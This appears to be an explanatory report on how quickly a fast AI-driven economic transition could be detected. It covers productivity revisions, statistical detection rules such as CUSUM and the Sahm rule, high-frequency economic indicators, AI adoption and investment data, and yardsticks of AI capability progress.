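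Their model detects changes in the trend a few years late and sometimes detects false ones around recessions. Its estimates for a given year change little after five years. The CBO's estimates have been less stable. The CBO first put underlying TFP growth, which is meant to exclude the effects of booms and recessions, at 1.2% for 2010. It had lowered that estimate to 0.6% before raising it to 3.0% in 2021. The official figure for actual TFP growth in 2010 had stayed near 3.0%, so the revision reflected a change in the CBO's view of how much of that growth was temporary.

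### Would a much larger change go unnoticed?

The productivity shifts of the 1970s and 1990s were hard to see because they were small compared with ordinary year-to-year variation. Each changed trend growth by roughly one to one and a half percentage points. Edge and colleagues note that this is about the same as the standard deviation of yearly productivity growth, a measure of how far a typical year strays from the average.

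Measurement error could not hide a change ten times larger, such as a rise in productivity growth from 2% to 12% a year. The highest first report in the table above is 4.9%. The largest revision to a yearly figure that Jacobs and van Norden found for the economy outside farming was 3.4 points, so an error of that size would still leave about two-thirds of the increase. In the standard burst, which is larger still, quarterly productivity growth would reach an annualised 100% if hours worked stayed the same, and a range of 7 points around the first estimate would not change anyone's conclusion. The five-year delays of the past are therefore no evidence that people would take five years to notice such a burst.

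People would also have good reason to abandon the old rule, because its small fraction makes sense only if the trend rarely moves much. If someone thinks the trend can shift in a year by as much as growth fluctuates around it, the same formula gives a fraction of 0.62 instead of 0.115, so they would accept most of a change after one year.

The pandemic caused a large, fast change in the economy, and official statistics showed the size of the slump almost at once. The regular employment surveys had missed the layoffs of late March 2020, so BLS used claims for unemployment benefit to estimate lost hours, while BEA used card payments to estimate output. BEA's first estimate for the quarter showed GDP falling at an annual rate of about 5%, and the next revision changed the output estimate that BLS used for productivity by only 0.3 points.

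Productivity was harder to interpret. The first estimate for that quarter was −2.5%, and two revisions brought it to −0.3%. For the second quarter, BLS first reported growth of 7.3% and then raised it to 10.6%, one of the largest revisions since 2000. Productivity rose because output collapsed and hours worked fell even faster, so a high growth rate alone isn't enough to show a technology boom. By the fourth quarter, productivity was shrinking at an annual rate of 3.8%.

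It may not reveal how long the change will last, either. If a standard burst ran from January to June with hours unchanged, yearly productivity growth would be 32%, then 10%, then 2% again. Anyone still using the updating rule would raise the estimated trend from 2% to about 6% by the end of the second year, when growth had already returned to normal. The estimate would then take more than a decade to return to within a percentage point of the true trend. Real forecasters would surely look at the quarterly figures and do better, but they would have to decide whether they had seen a one-time rise or the first stage of a lasting acceleration. The work of Goto and colleagues suggests that only later growth can settle such a question.

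The experience of the 1990s is most relevant to an acceleration that starts small. Suppose productivity is growing at about 2% a year, and AI adds one percentage point in its first year, two in the second, four in the third and eight in the fourth. Reported growth would be about 3%, 4%, 6% and 10%, subject to the usual errors. The first two figures would look like those from the strong years around 2000, when an initial estimate of 4.4% was later revised to 2.8%, so cautious forecasters would be right to wait for more data. By the third year, growth would be higher than in any year from 1990 to 2003, and few people would still attribute it to noise.

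Productivity also may not be the first thing to change. Crafts (2021) argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was a new method of invention, and that rapid productivity growth was not its main feature in the short run. An IMF article (2025) describes AI as a new method of invention too. If AI's main early effect is on research, even accurate and timely productivity figures might show little of it at first.

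## Detection rules and the price of speed

A detection rule turns a series of figures into a signal that something has changed. Lowering the rule's threshold makes it react sooner, but ordinary fluctuations then cause more false alarms. How much this trade-off matters depends mainly on the size of the change compared with the fluctuations.

### How many quarters it takes to see a shift

Suppose productivity normally grows at 2% a year, and annualised quarterly growth fluctuates around that rate with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points (the noise). Over several quarters the fluctuations partly cancel out, so an average over *n* quarters has noise of only 3 ÷ √*n*. A lasting rise in growth stands out once it is *z* times as large as this remaining noise, where *z* sets how strict the test is. Solving for *n* gives the number of quarters needed:

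n = (z × noise ÷ shift)²

If nothing has changed, an average this high comes up by chance about 2.3% of the time with *z* = 2 and about 0.13% with *z* = 3.

| Lasting rise in growth | Quarters needed, z = 2 | Quarters needed, z = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 | 81 |
| 2 points | 9 | 21 |
| 3 points | 4 | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 | 4 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 |

A one-point rise, roughly the size of the American speed-up of the 1990s, takes 36 quarters, or nine years, to detect at *z* = 2. Even then the chance of detecting it is only 50%, because the measured average is as likely to be below the true rate as above it. Raising that chance to 84% takes 81 quarters, or about 20 years. For a ten-point rise the formula gives 0.36 quarters, and the first quarterly figure would cross the threshold about nine times out of ten.

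Real productivity data suggest that 3 points is about right for the noise. Averaging over a year roughly halves independent quarterly fluctuations, so the yearly standard deviation of 1 to 1.5 points that Edge and colleagues reported implies a quarterly one of 2 to 3 points or slightly more. Recent figures also swing by about that much. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* gives annualised growth of 4.1% in the second quarter of 2025 and 4.9% in the third, but 1.9% over the year, so productivity must have shrunk at an annual rate of about 0.6% in the two quarters before those. A year later, third-quarter growth was 3.6%, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives 2.1% over four quarters.

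For very large changes, noise matters less than the publication lag (the wait before a figure comes out). Halving the noise would cut the time needed to detect a one-point rise from 36 quarters to 9. A ten-point rise can already be detected in one quarter, so halving the noise would save no time, but publishing the figure a month earlier would save a month.

The official US productivity figure for the third quarter of 2026 came out on 5 November, five weeks after the quarter ended, and Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported it the same day. Someone relying on that series would have waited four months for the first sign of a burst that began on 1 July. The wait was longer in 2025, when a 43-day government shutdown delayed the third-quarter release by two months, to 8 January 2026, according to The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity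 rebounds*. A standard burst running from July to December 2025 would have ended eight days before the release of any productivity figure that covered it.

### Adding up small surprises

The formula assumes that people know when the change began, so that they can average from that date. In practice they have to check every new figure for a change that could have begun at any time. Factories have the same problem when a machine drifts slightly out of adjustment, and many of them use a cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM. For productivity growth it would look like this:

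new total = old total + latest growth − normal growth − allowance (or zero, if the result is negative)

The rule signals a change when the total exceeds a threshold. The allowance is usually half the size of the shift people want to detect. It pulls the total back towards zero in normal times, so small positive surprises don't pile up indefinitely.

The example below uses invented figures. Normal growth is 2%, and growth moves to a higher rate from quarter 5. The rule is set to catch a rise of 3 points, so the allowance is 1.5 points and each quarter adds growth minus 3.5 to the total. The threshold is 15 points, five times the noise.

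| Quarter | Growth (%) | Growth − 3.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 6.5 | +3.0 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 7.5 | +4.0 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 5.0 | +1.5 | 8.5 |
| 9 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 7.0 | +3.5 | 11.0 |
| 11 | 5.5 | +2.0 | 13.0 |
| 12 | 6.0 | +2.5 | 15.5 (signal) |

The signal comes after eight quarters of faster growth, none of which reached the 8% that would count as unusual at *z* = 2. The total also gives a rough date and size for the change. It was last at zero in quarter 3, which suggests that faster growth began in quarter 4, one quarter earlier than it actually did. Growth since then has averaged 5.2%.

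Two important properties of a rule like this are how long it runs on average before a false alarm and how long it takes on average to detect a real change. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a textbook on quality control, gives both averages for this threshold and allowance. It compares them with those of a simpler rule that checks each figure separately and signals when one is more than three times the noise away from normal. The table converts the chapter's results into points of productivity growth. Both rules test for falls as well as rises.

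| Lasting change in growth | CUSUM: average quarters to a signal | One figure at a time: average quarters to a signal |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 1.5 points | 38 | 155 |
| 3 points | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 6 points | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 9 points | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 15 points | 1.7 | 1.0 |

CUSUM is far better at finding small changes and slightly worse at finding very large ones. According to SigmaXL's statistical software guide *Tabular CUSUM*, a lower threshold speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. Lowering the threshold from five times the noise to four cuts the average delay in detecting a three-point rise from 10.4 quarters to about 8.4, but it also cuts the average time between false alarms from 116 years to about 42.

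The rate of one false alarm every 116 years applies to a single series. Someone watching 50 unrelated series with the same rule would get a false alarm about every nine quarters. The calculation also assumes that extreme figures are as rare as in a bell curve, but they are more common in economic data. Productivity growth reached a misleading 10.6% in the slump of spring 2020, just below the 11% at which the simple rule signals a boom.

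### When the burst is over before the signal

CUSUM would catch a standard burst in productivity in the first quarter, when growth of 44% would raise the total from zero to about 40. But it could miss a smaller burst. Suppose growth rises to 9% for two quarters and then returns to 2%. Each of the two quarters adds 5.5 points, so the total peaks at 11, below the threshold of 15, and then falls by 1.5 points a quarter until it reaches zero. CUSUM would give no signal, even though productivity would have gained 3.4%, about five times what Acemoglu expects from AI in ten years.

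Averages over long windows have the same weakness, and averages over short ones miss slow changes. Using several window lengths at once addresses both problems. In the table, each window signals when average growth exceeds normal growth by twice the noise that remains in that average. The two paths have no random fluctuations, to keep the comparison simple.

| Window | Signals when average growth exceeds | 9% for two quarters | Lasting rise from 2% to 4% |
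|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 8% | After 1 quarter | No signal |
| 4 quarters | 5% | After 2 quarters | No signal |
| 16 quarters | 3.5% | No signal | After 13 quarters |

Each extra window adds another chance of a false alarm. In a normal quarter, one window has a 2.3% chance of exceeding its threshold by accident. With all three, the chance that at least one does rises to about 6%. It would be higher if the windows didn't overlap, because overlapping windows often give false alarms together. Getting back to 2.3% means raising *z* from 2 to about 2.4, which lifts the thresholds for the two shorter windows to 9.2% and 5.6%. The burst in the table reaches 9% in one quarter and 5.5% over four, so it would now fall just below both thresholds.

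Factories often accept this drawback and run CUSUM to detect slow drift alongside the simple rule to detect sudden jumps. That seems the right choice for AI too, since nobody knows in advance whether a transition would be sudden or gradual.

### The Sahm rule and the official committee

Economists have tested detection rules most thoroughly on recessions. The economist Claudia Sahm published the best-known rule in 2019. It signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous twelve months. If that low was 3.5%, the rule signals a recession at 4.0%. Unemployment figures come out within days of the end of the month, and statisticians barely revise them.

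In the United States, the rule has signalled recessions an average of 2.7 months after they began, and seven months after at worst, according to figures quoted in Michaillat's *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025). Results elsewhere are weaker. The OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) describes a test in 32 countries, each with its own threshold. The rule caught about two-thirds of recessions early, and about a third of its signals were false alarms.

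The Sahm rule also gave a false alarm in the United States. *Thinking About the Sahm Rule* (2024) lists monthly readings that rose from 0.27 in February 2024 to 0.43 by the summer. The jobs report of 2 August pushed the indicator above its threshold, but no official recession followed. Daniel (2024), in *This recession indicator is flashing red*, reported that Sahm was not worried that a recession was already under way. She had pointed out the year before that workers were still returning after a long labour shortage. People who start looking for a job count as unemployed until they find one, so the rate can rise without anyone being laid off.

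By contrast, the NBER committee that dates American recessions waits until it has enough data to avoid major revisions later, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*. That makes sense for a body that writes the official history, since it can't easily withdraw a recession and loses little by waiting a few months. But the committee has taken 6.3 months on average to announce that a recession had begun, and in 2008 it took eleven.

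Michaillat tried to do better with an algorithm that combines unemployment with job vacancies, because unemployment normally rises in a recession and vacancies fall. To test it, he used the algorithm to select a rule from only the data up to a given year, then checked that rule against what happened next. The algorithm gives a first warning when a recession becomes possible and a final one when it is certain. The table shows how many months after the start of the recession each warning came.

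| Recession began | First warning | Final warning | NBER announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| August 1981 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| August 1990 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| April 2001 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| January 2008 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| March 2020 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 1.2 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

The pandemic recession was the easiest to recognise, because unemployment rose from 3.5% to 14.8% in two months. As with a ten-point rise in productivity growth, the change was so large that noise was hardly a problem. Yet the NBER committee did not announce that the recession had begun until 8 June, after it had already ended in April (*Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements*).

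The algorithm also failed in 2023–24. It gave a first warning in October 2023 and by July 2024 rated a recession as certain. In September 2025 it gave another faint warning, with a recession probability of 12%.

### Why the earliest rule is rarely the best

Michaillat built 95,832 indicators by smoothing and combining the two series in different ways. Only 1,028 of them could detect all 15 recessions since 1929 without false alarms, and none of these used unemployment alone. So no version of the Sahm rule that he tried could have a perfect record at any threshold.

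Many rules fit the past perfectly, so he compared 34 ways of choosing among them, testing each on seven later episodes. The seven methods that chose the rules with the earliest first warnings ranked last. They had ranked in the middle until the slowdown of 2023–24, when the quickest rules gave the worst false alarms. The best method chose the rule that had reached certainty soonest. A rule that gives very early warnings may react to almost anything, so an early first warning is a weaker sign of a good rule than early certainty.

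Fifteen recessions are also too few to set an exact threshold. For any indicator, the true threshold must lie between the indicator's highest value outside a recession and its lowest peak during one. Only more recessions or near misses can narrow that range. After the false alarm, the algorithm switched to another rule, whose indicator had peaked at 0.47 points during the slowdown. That peak raised the lower limit for this rule's threshold from 0.35 to 0.47, while the upper limit stayed at 0.53. The new rule classifies the slowdown correctly, but only because Michaillat's data now include it.

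A problem may already have begun even if a cautious rule hasn't triggered. Employ America's *Even If Sahm Rules Might Not Be Right This Time* points out that people usually design recession rules to give no false alarms, so a recession can be under way for some time before the indicator reaches its threshold. It concludes that the rules are useful for responding to a recession but much less useful for preventing one.

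### Dating recessions from GDP alone

GDP has a poor reputation as a recession alarm because of its revisions. Michaillat recalls that the GDP figures available in January 2002 gave no clear sign of the 2001 recession. By the end of 2002, the revised figures showed three consecutive quarters of decline. A well-known model based on GDP signalled the Great Recession in January 2009, a month after the NBER committee announced it.

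In *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*, Sikand and Zhang (2026) tested whether a better rule could overcome this problem. They used GDP as first published, smoothed it over different numbers of quarters and measured how far it had fallen from its recent peak. They combined these indicators with 2,500 possible thresholds and found 137,457 rules that identified all 12 recessions between 1947 and 2021 without a false alarm. From these they selected two with especially consistent timing. One signals when smoothed GDP falls by about 0.15% from the previous quarter. On average, the two rules date a recession 3.04 months after it began.

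That delay looks too short to include the full wait for publication. The first GDP estimate comes out about a month after the quarter ends, so a recession that begins anytime from January to March can't appear in it until about late April. Even if every recession showed up in the first available figure, the average wait would be about three months, and smoothing should make a rule slower than that.

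The rules did less well on recessions outside the data used to choose them. With data up to 2014, Sikand and Zhang's method selected five rules, which all detected the 2020 recession and gave no false alarms. With data up to 2004, it selected a single rule, which had a perfect record on 12 past recessions. That rule then signalled about five and a half months before recessions began, on average, but gave four false alarms by 2025.

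GDP had one advantage over unemployment. The two GDP rules chosen with data up to 2021 showed almost no chance of a recession from 2022 to 2025, when the Sahm rule and Michaillat's algorithm gave false alarms. Output kept growing while the labour market cooled, so a second series of a different kind would have been useful. Adding more rules based on the same data helps less. Michaillat found that averaging several of them was usually no better than using the best one, probably because they tend to make the same mistakes.

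### No past cases to learn from

The United States has had a recession about every six and a half years since 1929, and people still argue about where to set the threshold for detecting one. A fast AI transition has never happened, so nobody can use past cases to measure how many transitions a rule would have caught and how late, or to choose among thousands of possible rules.

The rate of false alarms is easier to estimate than the delay, because there are nearly eighty years of quarterly data without such a transition. To estimate the delay, someone has to assume a size and length for the change, as with the standard burst, add it to real data and see when the rule responds. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the assumed change resembles a real transition. Even during the labour market slowdown of 2023–24, a fairly ordinary event, rules trained on almost a century of data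 gave the wrong signal.

False alarms are also a bigger problem when the event is rare. Suppose a burst has a 1% chance of beginning each year, and normal fluctuations in quarterly growth follow a bell curve. A rule that signals when a single quarter's growth is more than twice the noise above normal would give a false alarm about every 11 years. Even if the rule caught every burst, only about one alarm in ten would be real. With a threshold of three times the noise, false alarms would come about every 185 years, and roughly two alarms in three would be real if the rule still caught every burst.

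The stricter rule detects a standard burst as quickly as the looser one, because growth in the first quarter is far above both thresholds. It is slower when the change starts small, taking nine quarters instead of four to establish a three-point rise. There is no record of earlier AI transitions to show whether waiting the extra fifteen months would be wise.

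## Economic data that arrive sooner

A six-month burst that began on 1 January would be two-thirds over before any US GDP figure covered it. Other economic series appear weekly or monthly, and some cover a small part of the economy where AI might have a large early effect.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), an inventory of public data from the Federal Reserve, arranges such series in the order they are expected to move: AI gets better and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and only later do productivity and jobs change. In July 2026 it placed the United States in the "buildout phase". The order is based on earlier technologies, and a fast transition might not follow it.

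| Series | What it records | How often | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly Economic Index | Ten series on shopping, jobs and production | Weekly | 5 days |
| Electricity use | Power drawn from the grid | Hourly or daily | Days |
| ADP payrolls | Jobs, from a payroll company's records | Weekly | 2–3 weeks |
| Job openings and layoffs | Official survey of employers | Monthly | About 5 weeks |
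| Census Bureau business survey | Share of firms that recently used AI | Every two weeks | Weeks |
| Data-centre construction | Value of building work done | Monthly | About a month |
| Company accounts and earnings calls | Investment, and what executives tell investors | Quarterly | A few weeks |
| Productivity by industry | Output per worker or per hour | Quarterly | About 3 months |

Productivity data by industry come out later than GDP, but they can still give an earlier warning, because a change too small to notice in the whole economy may be obvious in one industry.

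### Weekly activity and electricity

The *Weekly Economic Index* (Lewis, Mertens and Stock, 2026) combines ten daily and weekly series into one number and has been published since April 2020. It is scaled to match GDP growth over four quarters, so a reading of 3% for a whole quarter would suggest that GDP was about 3% higher than a year earlier.

If the index tracked a standard burst perfectly, it would read 3.3% after one week and 7.9% after one month. The first figure would not stand out, since the actual reading for the week ended 21 November 2026 was 3.36%. Weekly readings are also erratic. In February 2026 the index jumped from 2.21% to 2.70% in a week, according to MNI's *US DATA* (2026). For the following week, YCharts' *US Weekly Economic Index* (2026) recorded 2.58%, which the Dallas Fed (2026) raised to 2.89% seven days later. But a reading of 7.9% would be far outside that range,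 and it would be available about five weeks after the burst began. The end of the burst would be harder to see, because the index compares output with a year earlier and so would stay at 43% for another six months.

This assumes that the index's ten series keep moving with output as they did in the past. They include shop sales, a consumer survey, unemployment benefit claims and tax withheld from pay (DatasetIQ, 2026). If AI raised output sharply while companies dismissed staff, jobless claims would rise and push the index down.

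The pandemic was the first big test of such indices. *Real-Time Real Economic Activity* (Diebold, 2020) followed an older Philadelphia Fed index as it appeared at the time. The index plunged and then swung with each new piece of data, but by mid-May it pointed clearly to brisk growth. This was about a month after the low point and more than two months before the first GDP figure for that quarter. The Weekly Economic Index did less well in the recovery. *High-Dimensional Conditionally Gaussian State Space Models with Missing Data* (2023) found that it showed a sluggish rebound, whereas two indices that also use GDP showed a sharp one. The paper suggests that the weekly series may cover only some sectors.

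Electricity use did very well in the same test. *Tracking GDP in real-time using electricity market data* (Fezzi and Fanghella, 2020) used it to estimate lost output in twelve European countries, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the official figures for the first half of 2020. But that slump came from closing workplaces, which use power. An AI boom could break the link between electricity use and output. If data centres use 5% of a country's electricity and their use doubles, total demand rises by 5% even if output elsewhere doesn't grow. More efficient chips would make electricity data understate growth, because AI output can then rise with no extra power.

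### Hiring changes before layoffs do

Payroll records arrive nearly as fast. ADP, which handles pay for many US companies, publishes a weekly jobs estimate. The brokerage Siebert (2026) listed the estimate for 7 February 2026 as due on 24 February. In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a monthly dashboard that uses ADP's records to track workers in occupations exposed to AI.

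The dashboard builds on a study which found that, after chatbots arrived, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to older colleagues and to less exposed occupations. 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo and colleagues, includes this result and adds that the effect comes mainly from weaker hiring. Narayanan cites similar evidence on programmers, whose employment is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than Federal Reserve economists think it would have without AI. Both figures depend on the comparison chosen, so an unrelated slump in technology hiring could account for part of them.

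Weekly claims for unemployment benefit, the fastest official labour series, can miss a fall in hiring because they mostly record people who lose jobs. Suppose a company has 1,000 clerks, a fifth of whom leave in a normal year, and it stops replacing them. After two years it has 640 clerks and has dismissed no one. Young people who would have filled those jobs usually can't claim benefit, because they haven't worked enough. Job advertisements would show the change at once, long before headcount had fallen much. But they would also fall in an ordinary downturn, and some firms advertise jobs they never fill.

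In 2026 the labour data showed a problem for some groups but not across the workforce. Carollo and colleagues describe the effects so far as small and mixed, with most of the transition probably still to come.

### What businesses report

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a large sample of US firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share that had at about 18% at the end of 2025. The Federal Reserve's data tables for *The AI Buildout and the Economy* show that the share rose in the first half of 2026, from 17% to 20% among firms with one to four employees and from 30% to 38% among those with at least 250.

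Other surveys give much higher figures. In one survey in late 2025, about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work, and 金融界 cites business surveys with results between 58% and 78%. Part of the gap comes from differences in wording, samples and whether results are weighted by firm or by worker. Suppose nine firms in ten have 5 employees and the tenth has 500, and that 20% of the small firms and 38% of the large ones use AI. Then 22% of firms use it, but those firms employ 37% of all workers.

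Mixing surveys, or changing the method within one survey, could therefore make adoption appear to jump when it hadn't. The Census Bureau changed its method in late 2025, after the reported share had risen by 68% in a year, and figures from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. Smoothing can make a real jump look gradual. The Federal Reserve tables average four survey rounds, so a sudden rise of 10 points would first appear as 2.5 points and take about eight weeks to show in full.

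The survey's worst limitation is that it counts a firm the same way whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or AI runs the whole billing department. Only about 10% of workers used AI every day in early 2026, according to 金融界. A fast transition could consist mostly of existing users handing more of their work to AI, which might barely change the adoption rate.

Executives' accounts are more detailed but less reliable. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at US firms and found that measured productivity gains lagged behind perceived ones.

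Researchers at the St. Louis Fed searched nearly 490,000 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, for sentences about productivity, and used a language model to pick out those about AI. IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls* reports that AI's share of these sentences rose from 1.5% in late 2022 to 15.6% in late 2025. About 95% of the AI sentences were about future gains, compared with 74% of the other productivity sentences. If that 95% share held in late 2025, under 1% of productivity sentences described a gain from AI that had already happened (0.05 × 15.6% = 0.8%). The St. Louis Fed's summary, *AI and Productivity* (2026), notes that AI's effects aren't clear in aggregate data.

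Executives have an incentive to promise investors gains from AI. If they began to report gains already made, that would be stronger evidence of AI's impact than another rise in the number of times they mention it.

### Spending on data centres

Spending figures record what companies have paid for, but three measures of the same boom show very different growth rates. In the Federal Reserve tables, data-centre construction was 23% higher in May 2026 than a year earlier. Investment in computers and related equipment was 72% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and capital spending by six large technology companies rose by 97%, from $79 billion to $156 billion.

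Each measure has a different flaw. Buildings are only a small part of a data centre's cost. The equipment figures include ordinary office computers. Company accounts include warehouses, and servers and networking gear made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. Company accounts also leave out much of the spending on data centres that companies lease, so they may increasingly understate the boom. None of the three growth rates is adjusted for price changes, and the price of Korean memory chip exports rose by 28% in the year to May 2026.

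Announcements come even earlier. 金融界 reports that companies planned over $1 trillion of new US data centres in 2025, compared with almost $300 billion the year before. Many of these may be finished late, because the wait for some gas turbines has grown from two years to more than five.

Rising prices were among the first economy-wide effects of AI. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres and higher software prices had already raised headline inflation. Consumer prices for a group of products that includes computers, video equipment and software rose by nearly 8% in the year to March 2026, after previously falling by about 3% a year. Price indices come out monthly, so they are a useful check on whether spending has grown faster than supply.

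Investment reflects what companies expect AI to do. A change caused by better software on existing chips could begin without a rise in spending, and a collapse in spending might only mean that investors had lost patience.

### More code, but not much more software

Software development is the clearest example of how an early measure can overstate AI's effect. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, records their work as they do it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers there. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier and compared how their work changed. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete code, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

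| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 1.3 |

Measuring software output by commits would show a gain of 180%, six times the 30% rise in releases. Using lines of code would exaggerate the gain more than fiftyfold.

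The effect shrinks because each stage needs human work as well as the output of the stage before. Someone has to review the code, for example, and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues describe this with a standard production formula. With the values that best fit the data on code completion, it becomes:

multiple at the next stage = (0.75 × multiple at this stage⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Code completion alone multiplied the number of lines of code by 3.3. Applying the formula once gives 1.55 times as many files, and four more steps give 1.09 times as many releases, compared with a measured figure of 1.10. Even with unlimited code, the formula would give only 1.09, so beyond a certain point the volume of code is almost no guide to how much software reaches users.

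Newer tools do better because they also take over some of the later stages. Demirer and colleagues think the gap between commits and releases may narrow as AI improves. Releases catching up with commits would be a more important sign than another jump in commits.

Even the number of apps released can overstate the benefit of AI. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the boom to about 100,000 in April 2026. But new apps did not attract more total use in their first three months in any of the four app marketplaces studied, whether use was measured by downloads or ratings. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

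The study could understate the eventual effect because, as Quartz (2026) points out, code written today may take months to reach users, and the data leave out software that companies write for their own use. Asking programmers wouldn't settle the question, because they can misjudge how AI affects their speed. In a trial by the research organisation METR, developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR later found signs of a speed-up with newer tools, but considered the evidence unreliable.

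The Stanford lab's Takeoff Tracker, described in *Tracking the economic singularity*, avoids this kind of exaggeration by measuring economic impact directly instead of using leading indicators, but it therefore gives less warning.

### One industry or the whole economy

The 2026 productivity figures that most suggest an effect of AI come from a single sector. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker in publishing, broadcasting, telecoms and data processing grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. Since 2010, growth has averaged 7.7% in the sector and 1.2% in the economy. If the sector makes up about 5% of output, its six points of above-average growth add 0.3 points to national productivity growth, about a third of the economy's one-point rise above its own average.

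This improvement is uncertain evidence of AI's impact. Data centres belong to this sector and employ few people, so building more of them raises the sector's output per worker even if their customers gain nothing. Output per worker also rises when companies cut staff faster than production. The FRED graph begins in 2024, too late to show whether the improvement started before generative AI.

A longer series is less encouraging. In the Federal Reserve tables, productivity in the industries most exposed to AI grew by an average of 1.5% a quarter over the year to early 2026, just as fast as in the year to early 2024. Productivity in the least exposed industries grew by 0.2%, but the gap between the two groups was wider in early 2019. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the national pickup in productivity mostly predates the spread of generative AI. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco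 Fed, made a similar point in Axios's *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). She said the surge is hard to link to AI investment and that companies say they haven't seen the productivity yet.

A hypothetical example shows why one sector is still worth watching. Suppose an economy's total output is 100 and one sector produces 5 of it. That sector doubles its output every year while everything else stays the same.

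| Year | Sector output | Total output | Sector growth | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 10 | 105 | 100% | 5% |
| 2 | 20 | 115 | 100% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 40 | 135 | 100% | 17% |
| 4 | 80 | 175 | 100% | 30% |

In the first year the economy grows by 5%, which could be mistaken for a good year. Its annualised growth in the first quarter would be only 3.8%, less than the United States recorded in the third quarter of 2026, but the sector's annualised growth would already be 100%. If the doubling continued, anyone tracking the sector's figures would have about three years' notice before the whole economy grew by 30% in a year.

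The advantage is greatest for smaller changes. If the same sector's growth rises by 20 percentage points, national growth rises by one point. With quarterly noise of 3 points in the national figures, detecting that one-point rise takes 36 quarters by the formula in the previous section. The 20-point rise can be detected in the sector's own figures in one quarter, even if their noise is 10 points. Because the sector is a twentieth of the economy, its figures show the change sooner as long as they are less than twenty times as noisy as the national ones.

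Someone has to choose the right sector to watch, though. If AI transformed drug research first, the information sector might still look normal. Watching every industry would avoid this problem but produce more false alarms.

A boom in one sector may also reduce sales in another. If 4 of the 5 extra units in the first year replace work that translators and design agencies used to sell, total output rises by 1% instead of 5%, but the booming sector's own figures are the same in both cases.

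## Measuring acceleration in AI development itself

AI companies are another small part of the economy where a fast transition might show up early. Their staff can use new models before anyone else, and the companies gain directly when research goes faster. Customers have to wait for a release and then change how they work, so national output would respond last. Forethought describes a feedback loop in which AI improves the methods for building AI, and this too would begin inside these companies. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that employees may already be using a new model to build its successor while the public has seen only the previous one.

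### Two yardsticks

The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete. It times human experts on various software tasks, then gives the same tasks to the model. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours. This is how long human experts would take, and the model may need much less time.

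Researchers estimate the rate of progress by plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the models' release dates and fitting a straight line. The slope is the logarithmic growth rate, which gives the doubling time in the same way as for output. If horizons grow tenfold a year, they double about every three and a half months.

The other yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from the results of dozens of benchmarks (standard tests for AI). Its method resembles the one exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index based on maths questions:

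chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and *a* sets how quickly that chance rises with ability. Epoch AI finds the abilities and difficulties that best match all the results, then scales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) gets 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) gets 150.

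The scale has no natural zero, so percentage growth and doubling times are meaningless. Progress is the slope of a line through the scores, in points per year, and "twice as fast" means twice as many points per year. A ten-point gain near the top of the scale may not be the same size of improvement as one near the bottom.

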